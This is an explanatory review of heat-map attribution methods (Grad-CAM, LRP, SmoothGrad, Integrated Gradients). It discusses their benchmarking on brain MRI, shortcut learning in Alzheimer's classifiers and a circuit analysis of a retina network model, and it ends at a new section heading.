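Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because that layer combines complex features with some remaining information about position. It sets negative values to zero because, in a photograph, regions that count against "cat" probably belong to other objects. The map L is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in the photograph classifiers used in the original paper, and software enlarges it to cover the image.

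GradCAM is the most popular of the three for brain images. In one review of medical imaging, Siegel and colleagues counted 23 uses of GradCAM and its close relatives on brain images, five of LRP and none of SmoothGrad.

### One network, opposite explanations

The choice of method can reverse a study's conclusion. The ventricles, fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, grow with age and in multiple sclerosis (MS). Networks that estimate age from a scan tend to overestimate the ages of patients with neurodegenerative conditions, and many researchers assume the networks mistake the effects of disease for ageing.

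Siegel and colleagues trained a network to predict age from the brain scans of healthy people. They computed heat maps for 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and for controls matched on age, sex, education, income, genetic background and other factors. They kept only the parts of each map that raised the predicted age and compared the two groups voxel by voxel.

LRP, GradCAM and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network) assigned more importance to the area around the ventricles in MS patients than in controls. SmoothGrad, input times gradient and DeepLift (which compares the network's activity with its activity for a reference scan) assigned less importance to it in patients. The first result suggests that the network mistakes MS for ageing. The second suggests that it has learned to discount the disease, perhaps because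 the training data included undiagnosed patients. The methods disagreed in the same way on a second network with different starting weights.

Taken alone, the SmoothGrad and LRP explanations could both be true because the methods measure different things, although Siegel and colleagues conclude otherwise. If the predicted age rises with ventricle size and then levels off, a patient's large ventricles could account for many of the predicted years even though a slight further enlargement would add nothing. Smilkov and colleagues describe this problem, known as saturation, and list LRP and DeepLift among the methods designed to handle it. But DeepLift agreed with SmoothGrad here, so saturation is unlikely to fully explain why SmoothGrad and LRP disagree.

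### Building a target with a known location

A surprising heat map may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network uses a surprising feature. For example, a network trained to predict the volume of the hippocampus could estimate it from the ventricles, because the sizes of brain structures are correlated. To separate the two possibilities, Siegel and colleagues changed what the network had to predict and left the scans alone. They used scans from 45,760 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and ten standard measurements such as the volume of the left caudate, a structure deep in the brain. They corrected each measurement in three steps:

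1. Collect many other measurements of the same brains, leaving out all those related to the target region.
2. Use principal component analysis to extract the main patterns in which these measurements vary together, such as overall brain size.
3. Predict the target measurement from these patterns by linear regression and keep the residual, which is the part the patterns do not predict.

The residual became the network's new target. The researchers chose how many patterns to remove by visually inspecting maps of how strongly each voxel correlated with the residual. The number ranged from 15 for the brain stem to 425 for the gyrus rectus, a strip of the frontal lobe.

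To check that the information was now confined to the target region, the researchers trained new networks on scans with that region blanked out. The share of variance explained (R²) fell from 0.88 to 0.03 for the caudate, from 0.72 to 0.04 for the hippocampus, and to zero for seven other targets. The brain stem failed the check because its R² fell only from 0.77 to 0.31.

The check has two weaknesses. First, the researchers also blanked out a margin around each region, which the paper gives as 20 millimetres in one place and 2 millimetres in another. With the wider margin, the check would show only that the information lies somewhere near the region. Second, the check would not detect a region used as a suppressor, although a faithful map would highlight it. The network may need to examine the rest of the brain to compute the residual, which is defined relative to it. Siegel and colleagues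 acknowledge this and argue that biomedical users want to see the regions directly related to the target. That preference is reasonable, but it means that importance outside the target region is not always an error.

The corrected measurements were the first of four stages, which became steadily more like clinical practice:

| Stage | What the network predicts | Known answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
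| 1 | One corrected measurement | The measured region | R² of 0.27 to 0.88 |
| 2 | An "artificial disease" that combines two corrected measurements | Both regions | 83 and 80 per cent correct |
| 3 | The volume of white-matter lesions | Each person's lesions, outlined by software | R² of 0.93 |
| 4 | Age | None, only 17 regions that earlier studies linked to ageing | Not comparable |

In stage 2, people had the first artificial disease if the area of their gyrus rectus was in the top 40 per cent and the volume of their caudate was in the bottom 40 per cent. The researchers left out anyone in the middle fifth on either measurement. About a quarter of the remaining participants had the disease, so a network that labelled everyone healthy would have been right about 75 per cent of the time. The networks learned only part of the rule. Stage 4 checks plausibility, and a method could pass it by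 drawing familiar anatomy regardless of what the network had learned.

### How the methods scored

Before scoring the maps, Siegel and colleagues discarded the signs, smoothed the maps and removed everything below the 99th percentile. They had tried five cut-offs, and this one gave the best results in nearly all cases. They used three metrics:

- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total importance that falls inside the known region.
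- The true positive rate is the share of scans in which the known region ranks among the three most important regions.
- The false positive rate is the share of scans in which some point more than 2 centimetres outside the region scores above the 99th percentile of the scores in and around it.

For LRP, they tried four combinations of rules, all of which used either the z⁺ rule or α = 2, β = 1 in the middle layers. The table gives true positive rates for SmoothGrad and GradCAM, and false positive rates for SmoothGrad and LRP:

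| Corrected measurement | True positives, SmoothGrad | True positives, GradCAM | False positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.11–0.45 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.26–0.48 |
| Caudate, volume | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.41–0.72 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.86–0.99 |
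| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.63–0.86 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.08–0.22 |

SmoothGrad almost never missed the right region. GradCAM found four of the eight targets in most scans and the other four rarely or never, so the paper's conclusion that it "consistently failed" is too strong. GradCAM is still unusable in practice, because a researcher studying a real diagnosis would not know whether the relevant region was one it could find. Using an earlier layer with a finer grid did not solve the problem, because it raised the rate at which GradCAM found the hippocampus from 0.06 to 0.65 but lowered the rate for the caudate from 0.84 to 0.08.

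LRP often produced false positives, but a single misplaced bright spot is enough for a scan to count as one, so a rate of 0.86 does not mean that 86 per cent of the importance was in the wrong place. SmoothGrad also beat every version of LRP and GradCAM on relevance mass accuracy averaged over the tasks (p < 0.00001). The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the tests with a different type of convolutional network.

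Input times gradient, which is equivalent to using LRP-0 in every layer, also did well. This suggests that the problem is with the other LRP rules rather than with passing relevance backwards. Siegel and colleagues suspect that those rules shift importance towards sharp boundaries between tissue and fluid, and that extreme voxel intensities amplify the effect. They also suspect that the rules do harm by discounting negative contributions. Ignoring evidence against "cat" may help to outline a cat, but a network that estimates cortical thickness needs the signs of thin cortex as much as the signs of thick cortex. GradCAM may have the same problem, since it sets negative values to zero in its last step. Nobody has yet tested these causes separately.

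The argument for using SmoothGrad instead of input times gradient or DeepLift depends more on how the heat maps are interpreted than on their scores. Input times gradient uses a baseline of zero, which in a brain scan means no tissue. DeepLift needs a reference scan, and there is no obvious choice. SmoothGrad needs neither a baseline nor a reference scan, but the user still has to choose the amount of noise.

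### The ranking reverses on photographs

Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on 7,769 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, using outlines of the labelled objects as the known answers. LRP and GradCAM now had high relevance mass accuracy, and SmoothGrad did worse. The researchers concluded that developers had tuned LRP and GradCAM to photographs, which contain large objects with sharp edges, while the informative features of a brain scan are often small and diffuse.

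The reversal is good evidence that how well a method performs on photographs is not a reliable guide to how well it performs on brain scans. It is weaker evidence about the reason, because the tests differed in more than their images. The photograph network chose between classes, while most of the brain networks estimated a quantity. The researchers also discarded negative scores for photographs but used their absolute values for brain scans. An object's outline is also a poor substitute for a known answer, because a network may recognise a dog from its face alone, and a map that fills in the whole dog then scores no worse than one that marks only the face.

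### Watermarks that a network did or did not need

Clark and colleagues asked whether the importance of a visible feature depends on what the network learned about it. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each, in three settings. In the first, 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark, so networks could use it as a shortcut. In the second, half of each had the watermark, which made it uninformative. In the third, none of the training photographs had a watermark.

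The table shows how well the networks separated new cats and dogs. Each value is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), multiplied by 100. It equals the percentage of cat–dog pairs in which the network gives the dog the higher "dog" score, so guessing would yield 50.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked |
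|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row clearly used the shortcut, because their score fell from 92.3 to 79.0 when the watermark stopped being informative. A heat map that reveals what a network has learned should assign much more importance to the watermark for these networks than for those in the second row.

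The researchers made two versions of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without. They then divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels, so a value of 2 means twice the average. These are the mean values for cats with the watermark:

| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
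| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| LRP, ε-rule (close to LRP-0) | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |

Gradient SHAP is closely related to Integrated Gradients. Deconvolution sends a signal back through the network while discarding negative values. A simple edge detector that does not use the network scored 1.79. Without the watermark, the same pixels scored about 1.0 to 1.2 on the networks' maps.

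The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in these scores, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. This undermines a well-known demonstration by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who used LRP to discover that a horse classifier relied on a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings and found that a watermark stands out almost as much when it is useless for the task.

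They conclude that attribution depends mostly on how conspicuous a feature is in the test image and little on the network. The accuracy figures suggest a partial alternative explanation. Networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on images without one and 87.1 when half the images had one, so the watermark must have changed their outputs. A faithful map should therefore give it some importance, and the maps for these networks gave it the most. The study did not directly measure how much the watermark affected the outputs.

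A further experiment is harder to explain in this way. The researchers repeated the study with the brightness code inverted, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same and the networks classified them about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, the watermark now lowered the importance of its pixels, and Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal in two of the three settings. The likely cause, which Smilkov and colleagues had pointed out in 2017, is that a method that multiplies by the pixel's value can never highlight a pixel coded as zero. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still gave the watermark more importance, which suggests that edges were the cause there.

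Clark and colleagues found much the same in a second study, which used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the brightness of whole images. Every method except deconvolution assigned more importance to the lightness channel when images were brighter, whether or not lightness had been informative in training.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies found that LRP highlights conspicuous but uninformative structures. The disagreement would have to be about SmoothGrad, which Clark and colleagues did not test. They also did not test GradCAM, and used only one small type of convolutional network, on photographs. Siegel and colleagues did not test Integrated Gradients or Gradient SHAP. Haufe is an author of both papers, so the two groups are not rivals.

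Siegel and colleagues asked whether a map highlights the region that contains the information, while Clark and colleagues asked whether the map changes when a visible feature stops being informative. A method could pass the first test and fail the second if the informative region were always conspicuous. Conspicuousness cannot explain SmoothGrad's results in stage 1. An edge detector draws the same map of a scan whatever the network has learned to predict, but SmoothGrad's maps moved from the caudate to the insula to the orbital gyrus as the target changed. The ventricles are among the most conspicuous structures in a scan, yet SmoothGrad produced a false peak in only 4 per cent of scans when the target was insular thickness. The lesion stage is less able to rule out this explanation, because lesions are bright patches on the scans used there, and Clark and colleagues specifically warn about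 successes of that kind.

SmoothGrad is therefore the best supported of the three methods for structural brain scans, and Clark and colleagues' doubts apply to it only by analogy. Running it on their watermarked photographs would be an easy further test. Even an accurate map may highlight a shortcut the network has learned. Siegel and colleagues deliberately removed shortcuts from their tasks, but hospital data contain differences between scanners and patient groups that a network can exploit.

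The benchmark also gives some reason to believe the SmoothGrad version of the MS result, in which the network relied less on the ventricles in patients. But none of the four stages tested whether a method can detect a difference between two groups. A more direct test would be to digitally enlarge the ventricles in a healthy person's scan and in a patient's, and compare how much the predicted age rises.

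## An Alzheimer's classifier that read the brain's outline

Siegel and colleagues designed the targets themselves, so they knew which region of a scan contained the answer. Nobody knows this in advance for a real diagnosis, but researchers can remove one kind of information from the scans and check whether a network still learns to make the diagnosis. In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) classified tumours accurately without information about the tumour. They suspect that the radiologists who selected the image slices unintentionally left clues to the classification. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until Oskar Pfungst showed that it was responding to unintended cues from its questioner.

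Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*. They conclude that their networks relied on the contour of the brain, which the preprocessing software had sharpened, and hardly at all on the tissue inside it.

### Eight versions of every scan

Tinauer and colleagues took 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy controls matched for age and sex from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a widely used research database. Most people had several scans, so the researchers kept each person's scans together in the training, validation or test set. Otherwise a network could have scored well by recognising individual brains. Software then stretched each brain to fit a standard template, a step called non-linear registration.

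The researchers altered the scans by skull-stripping and binarisation. In skull-stripping, software estimates which voxels belong to the brain and sets the rest to zero. The estimated region is called the brain mask, and its border becomes a sharp artificial edge in the image. Binarisation turns voxels brighter than a threshold white and the rest black. The thresholds were 13.75, 27.5 and 41.25 per cent of the typical brightness of white matter. Binarisation removes the contrast between grey and white matter, along with any finer texture, and leaves only shape. At the lowest threshold, a stripped brain is close to a silhouette. The ventricles start to matter at the middle threshold, and the hippocampus at the highest.

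The network was small, with 0.3 million adjustable values. The published design it was based on has 42 million, enough to memorise so few scans. For each version of the scans, the researchers trained the network up to 30 times, using ten random divisions of the data and three sets of starting weights. The table gives the average percentage of test scans classified correctly, where guessing would yield 50:

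| Binarisation threshold | Skull left in | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 81.6 |
| 13.75% | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| 27.5% | 72.7 | 79.6 |
| 41.25% | 78.0 | 81.6 |

Individual runs typically differed from these averages by four or five points. Only the right-hand column shows stable performance across the preprocessing conditions, although the paper's abstract describes performance as stable across them.

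### Comparing the networks scan by scan

The researchers used McNemar's test to compare two networks. They gave both the same test scans and counted only the scans that exactly one of them classified correctly. If the networks are equally accurate, each should be right on about half of these. Suppose one is right on 28 and the other on 12. Forty flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only 1.7 per cent of the time.

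Tinauer and colleagues compared the other networks, run by run, with those trained on stripped, unbinarised scans. They compared accuracy, sensitivity (the share of patients identified) and specificity (the share of controls identified). After correction for the number of tests, 120 of the 600 comparisons were significant. Only 20 of these involved the three stripped and binarised versions or the strictest binarisation with the skull left in. The other 100 involved the remaining three versions, all with the skull.

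A non-significant result means little here. With 600 tests, the usual form of this correction requires a p-value below about 0.00008 for the strongest result, so a split of 28 to 12 would not be significant (the version in the paper is somewhat less strict). Each test set also contained only about 24 patients and 30 controls, and repeated scans of one person are not independent evidence. The average accuracies over as many as 30 runs are more persuasive, at 81.63 per cent with tissue texture and 81.56 per cent without it.

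### What the altered scans establish

Even without heat maps, the table supports the conclusions that a network of this type does not need tissue texture to reach its usual accuracy on these data, and that something close to a silhouette of the brain is enough for 78 per cent accuracy. An earlier study by the same group, *When texture does not matter* (Tinauer, Ropele and Langkammer), also supports the first conclusion. It found comparable performance with and without binarisation in a different selection of ADNI scans, all from one manufacturer's scanners.

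Neither conclusion shows that the network trained on ordinary stripped scans ignores texture, because the researchers trained separate networks on each version of the scans. If texture and shape both predict the disease, a network that receives both might use either, even if a network that receives only shape does just as well. To find out what the original network uses, the researchers would have to test it, without retraining, on altered scans, such as ones with the inside of the brain filled with a uniform grey.

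The table also gives only limited support to the claim in the paper's title that skull-stripping induces the shortcut. With the skull left in, the strictest binarisation raised accuracy from 71.1 to 78.0 per cent, although these scans had no brain mask and no artificial edge. Binarisation cannot add information, so the ordinary scans already contained whatever the network used to reach 78 per cent, but the network had failed to learn it from them. The ten points gained by skull-stripping may likewise come mostly from removing distractions. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* reports that skull-stripping raised the accuracy of a different MRI classifier from 78.2 to 82.0 per cent, and attributes the gain to the removal of noise. That explanation fits the results of Tinauer and colleagues at least as well as their own does.

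### What the heat maps added

The argument that the original network relied on the outline depends on heat maps that Tinauer and colleagues made with LRP, using the z⁺ rule, which passes on only positive contributions. For the stripped scans, most of the relevance lay along the boundary of the tissue. The maps for the three stripped and binarised versions correlated with the reference map at 0.51 to 0.58, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 for the versions with the skull left in. The lowest threshold, which leaves the least detail inside the brain, gave the highest correlation. The researchers took this as a sign that the important features are mainly in the volume and shape of the mask.

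LRP is poorly suited to testing this claim. Siegel and colleagues found that it often produced false peaks in the brain scans they used, and they suspect that it tends to highlight sharp boundaries. Skull-stripping creates such a boundary around the whole brain, so LRP might produce a bright rim even if the network relied on something else.

Some of the similarity among the maps for stripped scans comes from how LRP works. A voxel set to zero contributes nothing, so LRP gives it no relevance. The maps for stripped scans must all be blank outside the brain, while the maps for whole heads can have relevance in the scalp. The differences between scores within the stripped group, 0.58 against 0.51, are no larger than the variation between runs.

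### Whether shrinkage counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not the feature the researcher meant to study. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) found that Alzheimer's classifiers can use signs of race and sex in MRI scans when the training data are unbalanced. Brain volume is a less clear case, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors already use shrinkage of the hippocampus as a marker. Tinauer and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that skull-stripping steers the network towards "artificially introduced yet well-established features like volumetry". They call it a shortcut because they had hoped the network would find changes in the tissue itself.

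In an earlier study by the group, a simple model using only three brain volumes did about as well as the best neural network. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, used 264 scans of 128 patients and 378 scans of 290 controls, all from one scanner in Graz, Austria. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles in each scan. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 82.0 per cent. Convolutional networks scored 71.3 to 77.6 per cent with the skull left in and 77.7 to 82.1 per cent with it removed.

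The networks could have reached equal accuracy without measuring volume, and one result suggests that they relied on a less direct cue. Non-linear registration stretches a shrunken brain towards the size and shape of the template, so it should lower the accuracy of a network that measures overall size. In the 2022 study, the networks trained on stripped scans scored 77.7 per cent without registration and 82.1 per cent with non-linear registration. The difference is within the variation between runs, but there is no sign that registration lowered accuracy. Shrinkage is uneven, and Tinauer and colleagues point out that registration does not fully correct for it, so the network may have detected the remaining mismatch, which depends on both the disease and the registration software.

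Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, found that networks use brain shape to classify scans from different databases even when shape has no clinical relevance. Aligning the brains' contours with deformable registration removed the effect. The scans in the 2025 study had already gone through non-linear registration, but a classifier could still separate patients from controls using the near-silhouettes. Either the contours were not closely aligned or the brain mask contained some other information that distinguished the groups.

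The 2022 paper cites evidence that skull-stripping software can behave differently in different patient groups. If it tends to cut too deep, or to leave extra fluid, around shrunken brains, a network could diagnose the disease from the software's errors, which would clearly be a shortcut. Comparing the eight versions cannot show whether this happens, because all four stripped versions use the same masks.

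### What the network adds to biology

If the network has only learned to use brain volume, it adds very little. Neurologists already knew that Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and an easily understood formula using three volumes performs about as well. The equal scores with and without texture do not show that the disease leaves tissue contrast unchanged, because a small network trained on fewer than 2,000 scans may have failed to learn a subtle change.

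The best evidence for something beyond volume comes from a training method in the 2022 study, which rewards the network for placing relevance inside the brain:

L = L_class − Σᵥ RᵥMᵥ

L_class is the usual classification loss, Rᵥ is the relevance of voxel v, and Mᵥ is 1 inside the brain and 0 elsewhere. Because total relevance is constant, increasing it inside the brain reduces it outside. The best of these networks reached a balanced accuracy of 86.2 per cent, and its heat maps highlighted deep tissue beside the ventricles. Possible causes include enlarged ventricles, white-matter lesions and iron deposits, and the researchers could not tell which was responsible. The network's four-point lead over the logistic regression is smaller than its six-point variation between folds. Because training optimised the heat maps, they are not independent evidence of what the network uses.

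Much larger models seem to depend on shrinkage too. *RSNA's How Well Can AI-Based CAD Models Identify Alzheimer's Disease?*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which Kun Zhao and colleagues used 3,258 scans. The 223 patients whom the models wrongly classified as healthy had little shrinkage, but their levels of amyloid and tau, the proteins that define the disease, were comparable to those of correctly classified patients. Zhao believes these patients' brains resist the damage. This is a more interesting biological lead than the successful diagnoses, although the protein measurements, not the models, showed that the errors were informative, and a simple volume measurement might have picked out the same people.

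### Separating disease from preprocessing

Data from another hospital can partly test why skull-stripping helped. In ADNI, networks scored ten points higher on stripped scans than on whole heads. If the difference were much smaller elsewhere, the advantage in ADNI would probably have come from a feature of its scans or their preparation. Tinauer and colleagues also ran their final networks on scans from their own local studies, but they do not discuss the scores in the paper itself.

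Alzheimer's disease shrinks patients' brains wherever they are scanned, so a network that had learned a robust measure of shrinkage should keep most of its lead. But a change of scanner can also reduce accuracy for ordinary reasons. A logistic regression on brain volumes, fitted to ADNI and tested on the same outside scans, would show how much accuracy a model that certainly uses volume loses.

Several other controls would address the problem more directly:

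- Apply one standard brain mask to every registered scan. The outline would then be identical for everyone, and any remaining accuracy would have to come from inside it.
- Change the mask but not the brain, by using different skull-stripping software or moving the border by one voxel. A trained network that responds to the disease should give nearly the same output.
- Simulate shrinkage in a healthy person's scan and then run the whole preparation again. The 2022 paper proposes artificial scans in which researchers can adjust shrinkage and tissue properties separately.
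- Match patients and controls on brain volume, or test whether the network's output improves a prediction already based on volume. If it does not, the network has found nothing new that helps with diagnosis.
- Include people with other diseases that shrink the brain, and confirm Alzheimer's disease with amyloid and tau measurements. The clinical criteria behind the Graz diagnoses have a sensitivity of 81 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent when checked against pathology, so even a network that reproduced every label would sometimes be wrong about the disease.

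## A network model of the retina taken apart

Researchers claim that the hidden units of a network that predicts the retina's output correspond to retinal cells. Nobody expects this of the Alzheimer's classifiers, even though they take brain scans as input. Researchers can partly check the claim because physiologists have recorded from retinal cells for decades.

Photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals and pass them to bipolar cells, which pass them on to ganglion cells. The fibres of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve. Along the way, horizontal cells and amacrine cells adjust the signals, mostly by inhibition. The cells between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells are called interneurons. A cell is ON if it responds to brightening and OFF if it responds to darkening.

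### Three layers fitted to 26 cells

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, recorded from ganglion cells in salamander retinas while showing them photographs of natural scenes. The photograph changed every second and jittered in between, much as an image does on the retina when the eye tries to keep still. They then trained one convolutional network for each of three retinas to predict the firing of all the cells recorded in that retina, with 26 cells in total across the three.

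The first layer has eight "cell types". Each type is a single filter that covers a small patch of the picture and the last 400 milliseconds, and the network applies it at 36 × 36 positions. The second layer has eight more types, whose filters cover only space. The third layer combines the second layer's outputs into one firing rate per ganglion cell. Every layer ends with a threshold that removes negative values. The researchers chose three layers because signals in the retina pass through three strong thresholds, at the outputs of bipolar cells, amacrine cells and ganglion cells. Accuracy also stopped improving after three layers in an earlier version of the network, described in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2016).

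To estimate the noise ceiling, Maheswaranathan and colleagues correlated each cell's average response in one set of repeats with its average in another. The network's predictions came close to that ceiling and were far better than those of the traditional linear-nonlinear (LN) model, which applies one filter and then one nonlinear function. But each test had only 5 to 10 repeats, and the researchers note that more repeats would raise the ceiling. They also excluded cells that responded unreliably, which left only one ON cell among the 26.

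The more surprising result came from artificial stimuli that the network had never received in training. It reproduced seven effects that physiologists had discovered with such stimuli, including these five:

- Latency coding: a ganglion cell fires sooner after a stronger flash.
- Contrast adaptation: cells respond faster but less sensitively when contrast is high.
- Motion anticipation: activity in the ganglion cells shifts forward along the path of a moving bar, which compensates for the retina's processing delay.
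- Motion reversal: when a moving bar suddenly turns back, nearby ganglion cells fire together at a fixed delay after the turn.
- The omitted-flash response: when a regular series of flashes stops, a ganglion cell fires a large burst at about the time the next flash would have produced a response.

The network failed to reproduce one effect, in which some ganglion cells respond when an object moves differently from its background but not when the whole scene moves together. It had been trained on jittered photographs, in which nothing moved independently of the rest. New networks trained on films of swimming fish did show the effect. Networks trained on random flicker instead of photographs lacked the omitted-flash response and showed much less latency coding. A missing effect may therefore be due to the training stimuli rather than the design of the network.

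### Comparing hidden units with real interneurons

The researchers had trained the network only on ganglion cells, so they could test its hidden units against recordings from other cells. They had voltage recordings from 43 interneurons in other retinas, made while those retinas were shown a flickering checkerboard: 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 that could have been either. They ran the same checkerboard through the network, compared each interneuron with all 16 types of hidden unit at every position, and kept the best match. On average, the best hidden unit matched an interneuron about as well as the most similar other interneuron did.

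This is stronger evidence than most comparisons between networks and brains provide, because those comparisons usually match each neuron to a weighted sum of many units. Picking the best match from so many units inflates the correlations, but the comparison between real interneurons also used the best match. The researchers do not claim that the layers correspond to particular classes of cell, and some amacrine cells matched units in the first layer. They also point out that a hidden unit can excite some targets and inhibit others, which most retinal cells cannot do.

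The recordings measured the voltage in the body of the interneuron, and the researchers compared it with the hidden unit's activity before the threshold. A good match therefore shows that the two respond to similar features of the stimulus, but gives no information about the real cell's output synapse, a further limit that matters for the omitted-flash response.

### Dividing the output among the inputs

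To find out how the network produces these effects, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, used an attribution method called Integrated Gradients. Let s be the recent stimulus, written as a list of differences from a uniform grey screen, and let F(s) be the predicted firing rate. Assume that a grey screen produces no firing, so F(0) = 0. Now fade the stimulus in by showing αs and raising α from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

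dF/dα = Σᵢ sᵢ · ∂F/∂sᵢ

where the gradient is taken at the faded stimulus αs. Adding up these changes over the whole fade gives the final output:

F(s) = Σᵢ Aᵢ, with Aᵢ = sᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂sᵢ dα

Aᵢ, the attribution of input i, is the input's value multiplied by its average gradient during the fade. Unlike input-times-gradient scores, these attributions always add up to the output.

The earlier decoder y = 3x₁ + 0.5·max(0, x₂ − 12) shows the difference. If the first neuron fires once and the second fires 20 times, the output is 3 + 4 = 7. Input times gradient attributes 3 to the first neuron and 10 to the second, which adds up to 13 instead of 7. During the fade, the second neuron's count passes 12 when α reaches 0.6, so its gradient is 0 for the first 60 per cent of the path and 0.5 for the rest. Its average gradient is therefore 0.2, and its attribution is 20 × 0.2 = 4, which matches its contribution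 to the output.

A different path from grey to the stimulus could divide the output differently. Tanaka and colleagues chose the straight path because earlier work had proved that it meets several reasonable requirements. One is that networks that give the same output for every input, such as networks A and B in the earlier example, must receive the same scores.

### Dividing it among the hidden units

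To see how the network works inside, Tanaka and colleagues applied the same calculation to the first hidden layer. Before its threshold, hidden unit j has the activity zⱼ = Wⱼ∗s + bⱼ, where Wⱼ∗s is the result of applying its filter to the stimulus and bⱼ is its bias. During the fade, zⱼ changes at the constant rate Wⱼ∗s, so

F(s) = Σⱼ Gⱼ · (Wⱼ∗s), with Gⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂zⱼ dα

Gⱼ, the effective weight, measures how strongly unit j raises or lowers the ganglion cell's firing through all the later layers, averaged over the fade.

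These scores can tell networks A and B apart. When the two spots have brightnesses of 5 and 3, both networks give the left spot a score of 5 and the right spot a score of −3. Their hidden units score differently:

| | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Network B | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The retina network has 8 × 36 × 36 = 10,368 units in its first layer, and one score per unit is too many to understand. But physiologists usually use simple stimuli. If the whole screen flashes, a filter gives the same result at every position, so Wⱼ∗s is the same for all 1,296 units of one type. Adding the effective weights of those units then leaves one score for each of the 8 types. A moving bar looks the same all along its length, so adding along that direction leaves 8 × 36 = 288 scores. These sums are exact, but a type that excites the ganglion cell from some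 positions and inhibits it from others can have a misleadingly small total.

The last step is to keep the few types with the largest scores and connect each one directly to the ganglion cell, using its effective weight. Because the effective weights depend on the stimulus, this reduced circuit describes what the network does with only one kind of stimulus and does not replace the full network.

### A burst for a missing flash

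The hard part of the omitted-flash response to explain is its timing. For rates of about 6 to 12 flashes per second, the burst comes at a fixed delay after the next flash was due. Flashes are 167 milliseconds apart at the slowest of these rates and 83 milliseconds apart at the fastest, so the time from the last flash to the burst must be 83 milliseconds longer for the slow series than for the fast one. A plot of this time against the interval between flashes has a slope of 1, whereas the slope would be 0 if the cell merely responded to the end of the flashing.

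Researchers had earlier proposed two models to explain this. In one, bipolar cells oscillate and adjust their rhythm to the flashes, but recordings from bipolar cells did not show this adjustment. The other combined one ON and one OFF pathway. It shifted the start of the burst but not its peak, and the peak carries the correct timing.

The reduced circuit of Tanaka and colleagues has one OFF pathway and two ON pathways. The OFF type produces the small responses to the individual flashes, and the two ON types produce the burst:

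- Cell type 2 has a filter that peaks early and has a long tail, so it adds up the effects of several flashes. It contributes more when the flashes come quickly.
- Cell type 6 has a filter that peaks late and then falls off rapidly, so it reflects only the last flash. It contributes about the same at every rate.

With fast flashes, type 2 makes a large early contribution, so the burst peaks earlier. With slow flashes, type 2 contributes less and the later signal from type 6 dominates. Because the balance between the two pathways depends on the flash rate, the circuit doesn't need a clock. Unlike the earlier two-pathway model, this circuit shifts the peak of the burst.

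The details of the circuit are less certain than the general idea. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues, including Tanaka, reanalysed the response for the 2023 paper, they described two OFF types and one ON type, and one of the OFF types helped to drive the burst. Part of the difference may be in the labels. The 2019 paper classified a type by its filter and effective weight together, so an OFF filter with a negative weight would count as ON, whereas the 2023 paper seems to use the filter alone. The explanation of latency coding also changed between the papers, from slow ON inhibition cutting off fast OFF excitation to a mixture of excitation and inhibition in both pathways.

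The later paper added an important test, using a separate circuit with only three pathways, each with its own filter and threshold. This circuit reproduced the main features of the response, so three such pathways are enough to produce the effect. Experiments on the retina would have to show whether it produces the effect this way.

### Blocking inhibition in the mouse

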